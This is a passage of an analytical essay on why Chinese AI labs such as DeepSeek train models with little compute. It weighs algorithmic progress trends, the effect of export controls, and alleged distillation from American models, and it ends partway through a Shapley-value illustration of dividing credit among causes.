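Amodei has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because he was arguing for export controls that would hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, including DeepSeek. That is a reason to check his numbers, but the trend he assumed has held up fairly well, since the later central estimate of 6 would make V3 look even less exceptional. He also credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations", mainly in attention and mixture of experts.

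The Washington think tank CSIS reached the same conclusion in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, calling DeepSeek's gains a continuation of existing trends. Heim and Huang also consider V3's reported cost "not unprecedented". But CSIS relied on an Epoch AI estimate of threefold progress a year, so its agreement adds little new evidence about V3.

Scarcity could have contributed to DeepSeek's efficiency even if that efficiency was on trend. The trend reflects progress that labs made for many reasons, and DeepSeek might have fallen behind it without the pressure to save chips.

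### Why gains depend on a lab's size

A single yearly rate also assumes that a method saves the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained both at sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4, after subtracting the part that no model can avoid, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to a typical large training budget of 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM.

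A small lab that publishes a new method helps its larger competitors more than itself if the method saves a larger share of compute at larger scale. Suppose a method halves the compute needed by a lab that trains with 10²⁴ operations but cuts it to a quarter for a lab that trains with 10²⁵. After both adopt it, their runs are equivalent to 2 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations under the old method, so the larger lab's advantage grows from ten times to twenty.

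Scale dependence also makes the trend test less fair to small labs, because a rate of progress estimated from the largest models may be faster than a smaller lab can achieve. If so, V3 was more impressive than its position against that trend suggests.

Nobody knows whether this applies to DeepSeek's methods. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the later transformer improvements they tested gave about the same gain at every size, but they did not run experiments on mixture of experts. V3 uses more than a thousand times as many parameters per token as their largest model had in total. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains don't depend on scale because they had too little data to check.

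The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. A mixture-of-experts transformer gains about 63 percent a year over an LSTM as training budgets grow, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. V3 and Llama are both transformers, so a trend that starts in 2012 includes a large improvement that doesn't explain the difference between them.

### The claim that scarcity caused the innovation

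Brookings wrote in January 2025 that Chinese companies were creating efficient training methods "as a direct result" of the American controls. Zhang (2025), a law professor, similarly argued that the restrictions had had "the opposite effect" from the one Washington intended. The idea has lasted, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) still treats V3 and R1 as examples of innovation under constraint. The argument needs four premises:

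- The controls left Chinese labs with much less computing power than American ones.
- A lab that is short of computing power tries harder to save it.
- This effort produced methods that better-supplied labs were not developing.
- Without the controls, Chinese labs would have found these methods later or not at all.

DeepSeek was short of chips, but it is unclear how short. Amodei cited a report that it had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which he put within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. According to CSIS, the report counted 30,000 H20s among them. H20s do arithmetic much more slowly than H100s, so the whole fleet would amount to only about 25,000 H100-equivalents, and Amodei probably understated the gap. But only four other Chinese companies had as many A100s as High-Flyer in 2022, so DeepSeek, which became famous for its efficiency, was among the best-supplied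 labs in China.

American labs were short of chips too. CSIS notes that Nvidia could sell every chip it got, and that Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison described himself and Elon Musk "begging" Jensen Huang for more. RAND adds that American companies constantly optimise their models within fixed computing budgets. The pressure to economise was therefore not unique to China, though it was probably stronger there.

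The best evidence that restrictions increase research effort comes from an earlier American rule. In 2007, the United States restricted exports to China of 59 categories of goods with military uses, after dropping 18 others from its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent relative to the others.

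This supports the premise about effort quite well, but the two groups may have differed in other ways because officials chose which goods to drop partly by their military importance. The rule mainly covered machinery and electrical equipment and did not cover AI chips. More patents also don't show that the firms' technology was better than it would have been with the imports.

### The dates and costs of V3's methods

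If scarcity produced V3's methods, most of them should date from after October 2022 and come from China. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, lists 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and V3, with the date and country of each. V3 uses 17 of them:

| Origin of the method | Number |
|---|---|
| Published before the October 2022 controls | 9 |
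| Published later, outside China | 3 |
| Published later, by DeepSeek | 5 |

Twelve of the 17 therefore can't be a response by Chinese engineers to the controls. The five from DeepSeek could be, but their dates prove little because High-Flyer founded DeepSeek only in 2023. At least two of the five also build on American work. One tests a training technique that OpenAI had published, and another modifies multi-token prediction. Barnett warns that the list probably overstates the Chinese share because labs tend to cite their own research. Counting the methods also gives each one equal weight, although DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design and compressed attention mattered more to V3 than most of the others.

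DeepSeek's methods also took substantial compute to develop. Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in each method's original paper, and three of the five largest totals are for DeepSeek methods: its version of multi-token prediction, its compressed attention and its finer-grained experts. Each took about 4 to 5 percent as much compute as V3's pre-training. Recent methods tend to need larger experiments whichever lab develops them, but these totals fit Heim and Huang's view that a lab needs many chips to develop methods that require fewer.

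### Other labs with few chips or many

Labs that were not subject to the export controls have also built efficient models. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens, although distillation accounts for part of that. The institute has far less computing power than the large American companies, so its success fits the idea that scarcity encourages efficiency, but it is evidence against the idea that export controls were necessary for efficiency.

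In The Wire China, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND argue that if scarcity were enough to make a lab efficient, start-ups with little computing power would lead the field, ahead of companies that have spent more than $500 million on AI chips. That's a fair objection to the claim that scarcity is enough by itself. But Lin and Heim name no lab that tried to innovate with few chips and failed, and such labs rarely make the news. Without counting them, nobody can tell whether scarcity improved DeepSeek's chances or whether DeepSeek succeeded in spite of it.

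Epoch AI argues that labs with more compute probably find more methods, because they can run more experiments. It points out that the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI. Large labs can also pay for the best researchers. Epoch estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

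The benefits of some methods grow with compute, which strengthens Epoch's argument. Such a method may look unimpressive in a small test, so a lab that can't run a large one may discard it.

Barnett's data weakens the argument. About half of the 36 methods needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half could also have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Google's researchers trained the first transformers on one machine with eight chips, so Epoch's best example of a large lab's innovation didn't need a large lab's hardware. However, Barnett counts only published experiments, and the failed attempts before them may have used far more compute.

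The compute that researchers use to develop new methods is also growing, by about 2.5 times a year where the experiments involve substantial training. If the trends continue, developing a typical method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s. That would not exclude the better-funded Chinese start-ups, since MiniMax could already have rented about 8,000 chips with its research budget for the year to September 2025. More compute probably helps a lab find methods, but the evidence doesn't show that DeepSeek had too little to find good ones.

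### Whether scarcity changes what labs look for

Brookings and Zhang could best reply that scarcity changes which methods a lab looks for, even if the lab doesn't find more of them. Epoch AI accepts part of this. A lab with little compute has more reason to try a risky idea that could save a lot of compute, while a large lab may prefer a proven recipe because a failed run costs it much more. Barnett likewise expects scarcity to favour methods that are cheap to develop and suit smaller training runs.

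V3 provides some support for the scarcity argument. CSIS, which otherwise rejects it, concedes that DeepSeek prioritized efficiency methods that suited the H800's limits. V3's four-machine limit is a good example, but it didn't reduce the number of operations in training. The controls may therefore explain some of V3's engineering for slow links much better than they explain its low training compute.

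The Diplomat (2025) suggests that, without the controls, Chinese companies might have copied American companies' massive capital investment. That's plausible, since CSIS says leading Chinese firms were spending nearly as much on data centres as American ones before the controls. But American labs improved their methods while spending heavily, so Chinese labs could have done both too. High-Flyer also had its own reasons to care about efficiency. CSIS describes it as obsessed with the speed of its computers long before the controls, because a tiny delay can lose money in high-frequency trading.

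Scarcity could also have made DeepSeek both more efficient and less successful. With more chips, its engineers might have spent less effort on saving compute and still built a better model, because they could have trained a larger one and tested more ideas. Liang's complaint about the chip embargo suggests he would have preferred more chips, even if that had made DeepSeek less efficient.

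## Learning from the outputs and ideas of American models

Distillation from a rival's model saves computing only if another company has built that model first, whereas a better chip, a better-written program or a better training method would save computing even for a lab with no competitors. Yet the saving appears in the distilling lab's own figures as low training compute, just as it would with a better method. Analysts who divide the credit only among hardware, vendor help and algorithms will therefore tend to count copied skills as algorithmic innovation.

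Suppose one lab uses 10²⁴ operations to teach a model to solve hard programming problems, and a second lab then uses 10²² operations to train its own model on the first model's answers. The second lab looks a hundred times as efficient, but the two together have used slightly more computing than the first lab did alone. Outsiders can't tell from the second lab's figures how much computing it would have needed without the first model.

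### Copied answers, borrowed ideas and bought data

A lab can build on work that somebody has already paid for in at least four ways.

| What the lab uses | What it saves | Who paid for the original work | What the lab still pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from a rival's model | Much of the trial and error behind a skill | The rival | Access to the model, a base model of its own and further training |
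| Answers from its own larger model | Training compute for the smaller model | The lab itself | The larger model |
| Ideas from other labs | Failed experiments | Whoever found the idea | A full training run |
| Data and environments that vendors already sell | Designing and checking the material | The vendor and its earlier customers | The purchase price and the training |

Epoch AI points out that distillation, in the strict sense, means training a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to all possible outputs. A lab can do that with its own models, but from a rival's model it normally gets only the finished text, which carries less information, and much less data overall. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a far larger one, so the students saw as much data as their teacher. Epoch AI thinks an outside customer would struggle to do the same.

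A lab that distills its own model still has to train the teacher, and that training counts toward the lab's development compute. DeepSeek, for example, used compute to train the specialist models that it distilled into V4.

Training on a rival's answers has become more attractive as reinforcement learning has grown, because a model that learns from finished solutions can skip many of the failed attempts that reinforcement learning involves. American firms now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times.

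Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are sets of tasks with software that checks the model's attempts. A lab that buys them late may pay less than the first customer, because a vendor can resell the same tasks once someone has paid for their design. This mostly saves money and staff time, since the buyer still has to train its model on the tasks. The size of the saving is unclear without the prices that early and late buyers paid.

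### What DeepSeek's distillation of R1 achieved

The best-documented experiment involves no American model. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. There were about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Epoch AI lists these scores, in percent:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
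| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5 student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students, MATH is a larger collection of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer choices each.

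The largest student scored close to R1 on all three tests, but it uses nearly as many parameters per token, so it saves memory more than arithmetic. The 7B student uses less than a fifth as many per token as R1. It kept 95 percent of R1's score on MATH but only about 70 percent on AIME and GPQA. The smallest student still did well on MATH but scored only 9 points above chance on GPQA.

The extra training took very little compute. One pass over 4 billion tokens takes the 32B model about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is about a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1 and its base model. The true saving in compute is much smaller than that ratio suggests, because Alibaba had already pre-trained the student and DeepSeek had already trained the teacher.

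Epoch AI instead looked at how much less pre-training compute the distilled models needed to reach a given score. They needed several times less on GPQA and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

The table doesn't include the student models' scores before distillation. Hindustan Times cites a study that gives scores before and after for one small model, which DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. Its score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. That is a large gain for a small amount of training, but it is again only in mathematics.

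### Why narrow tests exaggerate the gain

GPQA and MATH give such different estimates of compute savings partly because of the method for converting scores into compute. If pre-training alone raises MATH scores slowly, an ordinary model would need an enormous amount of it to match even a modest gain from targeted training, so the conversion produces a huge saving. But the extra pre-training would also have taught the ordinary model a great deal besides mathematics that the distilled model never learned.

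The student models probably also learned from R1 to write out long reasoning before they answer. If so, part of their gain comes from using more compute on each answer, which a comparison of pre-training compute does not include.

Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3 used a sixth as many training tokens as rival open models of its size, and therefore about a sixth as many operations. Its developers also improved other parts of training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed in that project. Another lab could save more with a better teacher model or more data.

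OpenAI's "mini" models are another rough guide. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, but the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. This evidence is about model size, and it isn't clear how much training compute a smaller model saves.

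Epoch AI's guess, which it calls weak, is that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. That seems reasonable, though the evidence comes from a few cases measured in different units. If the guess is right, distillation is one of the larger contributors to the Chinese labs' efficiency, at least comparable to the twofold saving that Moonshot reported for Muon.

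### How fast ideas spread between labs

A lab that borrows ideas doesn't have to search for a method, but it still has to train the model. In Epoch AI's clearest example, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information about its design. Epoch AI estimates that the team's version took 1.4 × 10²¹ operations to train, compared with 3 × 10²¹ for the original. The team's version also scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for the original, so part of the reduction in computation came from accepting a weaker system.

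Language models followed a similar pattern. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. They didn't know OpenAI's method, but they knew that such a model was possible, which made it much safer to commit staff and chips to building one. When DeepSeek trained R1 for $294,000, it therefore benefited from a discovery that OpenAI had paid for, although it still had to work out its own method.

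American labs can also copy DeepSeek's published methods, so copying does little to offset a tenfold gap in compute. A lab that copies a new method needs time to make it work and perhaps three more months to train a model with it, while the leading labs keep improving theirs. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on research computing than on final training runs, which suggests that copied ideas have not replaced their own experiments.

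### What American companies and agencies allege

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after R1's release. In a memo dated February 12, 2026, it told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs", as Bloomberg reported in Taipei Times (2026).

Anthropic published the first detailed counts eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese labs: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, violating Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on access from China. Their requests focused on programming, software tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during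 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that it highly valued the newest model's answers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers. This time the company gave counts for five labs, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The counts cover such different periods that the daily averages are more informative than the totals.

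| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's total is half of Moonshot's, but in the two weeks Anthropic covered, DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges a day as Moonshot. On each of those days, DeepSeek had more than five times the number of exchanges Anthropic had attributed to it in February. The labs may have been distilling much more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

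The US government took up the accusation in April 2026. Michael Kratsios warned about the campaigns in a White House memo, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). According to TechRadar, the State Department then asked American diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

On September 8, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued their own warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of running such campaigns, and called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is good evidence that the labs valued the data but doesn't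 establish how much it improved their models.

### The case against DeepSeek's cost figure

The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data from distillation. They list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At most four of these, all from the GPT-4 family, could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, because the others came out later. GPT-5, for example, came out in August 2025, seven months after R1 and after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the $5.6 million covers only the original V3.

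V3's most striking result, from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, is also hard to explain by distillation. DeepSeek compared the two models as they were before post-training, the stage in which labs mostly use another model's answers. American models' outputs could have helped V3 in that comparison only if they were in its pre-training text.

Some Chinese models were probably trained on text generated by American models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages that could include AI-generated text. Such text may also be why Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as ChatGPT or Claude. These misidentifications are weak evidence of deliberate distillation, since the web contains many conversations with both.

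In written testimony to the House China committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described DeepSeek's R1 as the product of the first widely publicised distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper that describes using external data to improve R1. External data could come from many places, so that description alone doesn't establish that DeepSeek used an American model.

For Kimi K3, the agencies allege that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, so its answers could have shaped the last stage of K3's training, but hardly the pre-training, which took most of the compute.

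### What the number of exchanges leaves out

Some of the exchanges counted never produced training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's answers to the customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to Z.ai, which used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Labs also used Claude to grade their own models' answers and to write research software, which could improve a model without adding Claude's text to its training data.

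The counts also miss some data. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and counting SenseTime's own requests doesn't capture those conversations. Requests to OpenAI's or Google's models are missing too, because Anthropic sees only its own service.

Converting exchanges to tokens gives a rough idea of whether the amounts matter. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Epoch AI cites, suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would then contain 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks roughly that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain only 1.5 billion tokens, enough to teach some specific skills but less than half as many as in the R1 set.

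These are upper limits, because a lab may discard most of what it collects. Nobody outside the labs knows how many answers were kept after filtering, how often the models trained on them, or how well the same models would have done without them. The most useful evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one with the American models' answers and one with the best substitute the lab could make itself.

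Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In September it added that distillation had delivered significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It did not quantify either claim. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and only Anthropic can check most of the account records behind its counts. Just Security concluded from the February disclosures that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. The disclosures support that conclusion but do not show how much distillation contributed.

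Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit it. But a chip shortage would hamper a lab much more in building the base model and in reinforcement learning than in distillation itself. Training a model like V3 on 130 billion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²² operations, less than 1 percent of the operations in V3's pre-training.

### The Chinese replies and the Reuters documents

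The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. Its spokesman Liu Chang later dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory. The agencies alleged only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it directed them.

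Chinese officials were more measured in private. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but breaking them isn't necessarily a crime, and Reuters notes that distillation itself is legal.

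In November 2026, Reuters published a review, carried by The Straits Times, of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. These records are valuable because Chinese researchers, not American accusers, wrote most of them for their own purposes. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

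A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation, or training on another model's outputs, appeals to labs because they can pay for one expensive answer and then train on it repeatedly. The documents show that Chinese labs commonly did this with American models, often openly. But the examples are mostly small projects that improved particular skills, and they don't show how much American output went into the flagship models. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation for manufacturing and other industries but don't tell companies to use American models.

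### Why distillation alone isn't enough

Distillation can give a model a good start in reasoning, but Lambert argues that strong performance across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A lab that distils therefore still needs training environments, fast software for generating attempts and the chips to run it. The student model must also be large enough, and Epoch AI would be surprised if one a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.

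The leading labs can also withhold their best models. Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which isn't available to the general public. The company estimates that its safeguards for the public models have so far reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent.

A lab may get close to the leader by copying, but it has to find something new to get ahead. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Still, a lab can use the compute it saves by copying for its own research, so distillation could indirectly help it overtake the leader.

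Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, according to Hindustan Times, which cited a paraphrase of his remarks by the Chinese technology blog LatePost. He reportedly said that distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly allow ByteDance to pull ahead, and he acknowledged that the decision was causing the company to fall behind. If the report is accurate, the admission is some of the better evidence that distillation matters, since it came from a Chinese executive with no obvious reason to exaggerate its value. ByteDance has other revenue and can get by with weaker models for a while, but a start-up such as Moonshot or MiniMax may not be able to.

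## Whether the contributions can be given shares

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has made the most explicit attempt to give one of these causes a share. It estimates that distillation gives the Chinese labs about six and a half months of progress, or half the lead that America's extra computing power should produce. Under other reasonable assumptions, that share ranges from zero to more than two-thirds. Dividing credit among chips, vendor help and methods is even harder, because the effect of each depends on the others.

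### The Institute for Progress estimate

ChinaTalk described IFP's reasoning in December 2026:

- The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad.
- Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
- Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling R1 suggests that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months.

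That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, which matches what Chinese models show on tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from a non-profit that gives career advice. The episode compares distillation's contribution to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. That is correct if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months:

16 times = 4 doublings, so one doubling = 13 / 4 = 3.25 months

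6.5 months / 3.25 = 2 doublings = 4 times the compute

A doubling every 3.25 months is believable. It implies that the leading labs' effective compute, which combines larger training runs and better methods, grows 13-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, training compute would have to grow a little over fourfold. If methods improve sixfold, it would have to grow about twofold.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's rate gives just under 11 months. At the Astral Codex Ten rate, a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of 14 to 29 months, so distillation and everything else would have to account for a shortfall of 8 to 22 months instead of 6.5.

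The 16-fold ratio is also uncertain. The forecasting group AI Futures Project has used a ratio of five, though for the two countries' total compute rather than that of their top labs. A lab's total compute may be a poor guide to the compute behind any one model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect individual training runs less than a whole AI industry. American labs may also spend a larger share of their compute on serving users. If they used 60 percent of it for research and the Chinese labs used 80 percent, roughly what Voronoi's chart implies for Anthropic and MiniMax, the American advantage in research compute would be 12-fold and the expected lead would be under 12 months.

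The table shows how many months of the expected lead are missing at IFP's rate, and what share of that lead they make up.

| American compute advantage | Expected lead | Missing if the lag is 4 months | 6.5 months | 8 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 3.5 (47%) | 1.0 (14%) | None | None |
| 10 times | 10.8 months | 6.8 (63%) | 4.3 (40%) | 2.8 (26%) | 1.8 (17%) |
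| 16 times | 13 months | 9.0 (69%) | 6.5 (50%) | 5.0 (38%) | 4.0 (31%) |

IFP's own researchers put the lag at around eight months, rather than 6.5, in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). That would reduce the missing share to 38 percent. If the compute advantage were fourfold or less, compute alone would explain a lag of 6.5 months, leaving no share for distillation.

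### What else could fill the missing months

IFP's figure for distillation accounts for all of the missing 6.5 months, which leaves nothing for other causes to explain. This seems too neat, because the savings in the R1 experiments varied too much to measure distillation's value to the nearest month. They were enormous in mathematics but only severalfold on science questions.

Borrowed ideas could explain the gap as well as distillation does. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works could replicate a lab's results for a fraction of the original cost. A lab that skipped all the exploration behind OpenAI's 2024 models would have needed only about a tenth of the compute, a saving equivalent to almost 11 months at IFP's rate. No lab can skip all of it, but skipping even part could account for several months without any distillation.

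The labs' own methods are another possible explanation. ChinaTalk doesn't find this convincing, partly because Chinese innovations spread to American labs too. That is a good argument about the lag, but it has little bearing on how much compute training takes. If DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model and every American lab adopts it, DeepSeek's training runs take half the compute but the lag stays the same. Methods could therefore explain most of why V3 took so few GPU-hours and almost none of why China is only about seven months behind. Analysts who disagree about how much methods contributed are sometimes explaining different things, some the lag and others the training compute.

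Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones since early 2025. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that a cycle of distillation and release explains this steady lag better than independent innovation does. But IFP's formula would predict a steady lag even without distillation, as long as the ratio of American to Chinese compute stayed constant. A regular delay in copying ideas would also produce one.

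The China analyst Kyle Chan told the House China committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of both export controls and limited capital. AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that those companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025. Multiplied together, these differences imply a compute gap of about 6.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price accounts for about a quarter of that gap and the lower spending for three-quarters. The controls' share could be larger, since Chinese companies might have spent more if they had been free to buy the best chips.

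### How far behind the Chinese models are

All of these calculations depend on the capability lag, the number of months since the leading American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

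The lag changes in steps because labs release models only every few months. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 in July 2025, three to four months after models from Google and OpenAI had reached about that level. Two later Chinese flagships, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 on December 1, scored slightly lower. By then the American models with similar scores were seven to eight months old, so the lag measured in December was about twice as long as the lag measured in July.

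The scores are also uncertain. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this interval covers more than five months of progress. That is nearly as much as the 6.5 months that IFP attributes to distillation, although averaging over many models reduces the error.

Release dates also bias the result. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, based on its author's personal estimate. If Chinese labs tune their models to well-known tests more than American labs do, their models will look better on the index than they are in ordinary use. Distillation aimed at particular skills could have a similar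 effect.

Other measurements from 2026 differ somewhat. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek wrote that V4 trailed the best models by about three to six months. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. These figures broadly agree with Epoch AI's average, but a difference of two or three months is large when the entire contribution attributed to distillation is 6.5 months.

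### The ChinaTalk and Khan estimates

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It calls this advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. Drafting includes distillation and a follower's other savings, such as borrowed ideas and cheaper training data, as well as stolen secrets.

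The total appears to add IFP's 6.5 months for distillation to Epoch AI's average lag of seven months. It doesn't include the author's adjustments. Adding two months for models that American labs keep in-house would bring it to about 15.5 months, and the author also suspects that drafting as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. The published range is therefore lower than the article's reasoning implies.

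Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months and reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates it could almost double without distillation. Distillation would then reduce the gap by up to three to six months, which at IFP's rate is equivalent to having just under two to just under four times as much compute.

The IFP, ChinaTalk and Khan estimates all imply that American models close about half of the gap that would otherwise exist, but their agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk builds on IFP's number, and Khan co-wrote IFP's August report, so his estimate may come from the same work. The three also measure slightly different things. If 6.5 months is the value of drafting as a whole, distillation alone must be worth less.

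### How the order of the causes changes their credit

Even perfect measurements might not give each cause a unique share. Consider a lab with two ways to reduce the chip time that a training run takes, a sparse model design and better communication between chips. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Model design | Ordinary communication | Better communication |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100 units of chip time | 100 units |
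| Sparse | 20 units | 10 units |

In this example, better communication helps the sparse model, which constantly sends tokens between chips, but not a dense model, whose chips rarely wait for data. Together, sparsity and better communication reduce chip time tenfold.

If the lab improves communication first, chip time stays at 100, and the sparse design then cuts it to 10, so the sparse design gets all the credit. If the lab adopts the sparse design first, chip time falls from 100 to 20, and better communication then halves it to 10, so communication gets credit for a factor of two. The lab ends up with the same model and the same chip time in either order.

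The Shapley value, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages the credit over every possible order. The savings here are factors, so the average should use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

sparse design: (log 10 + log 5) / 2 = 0.85

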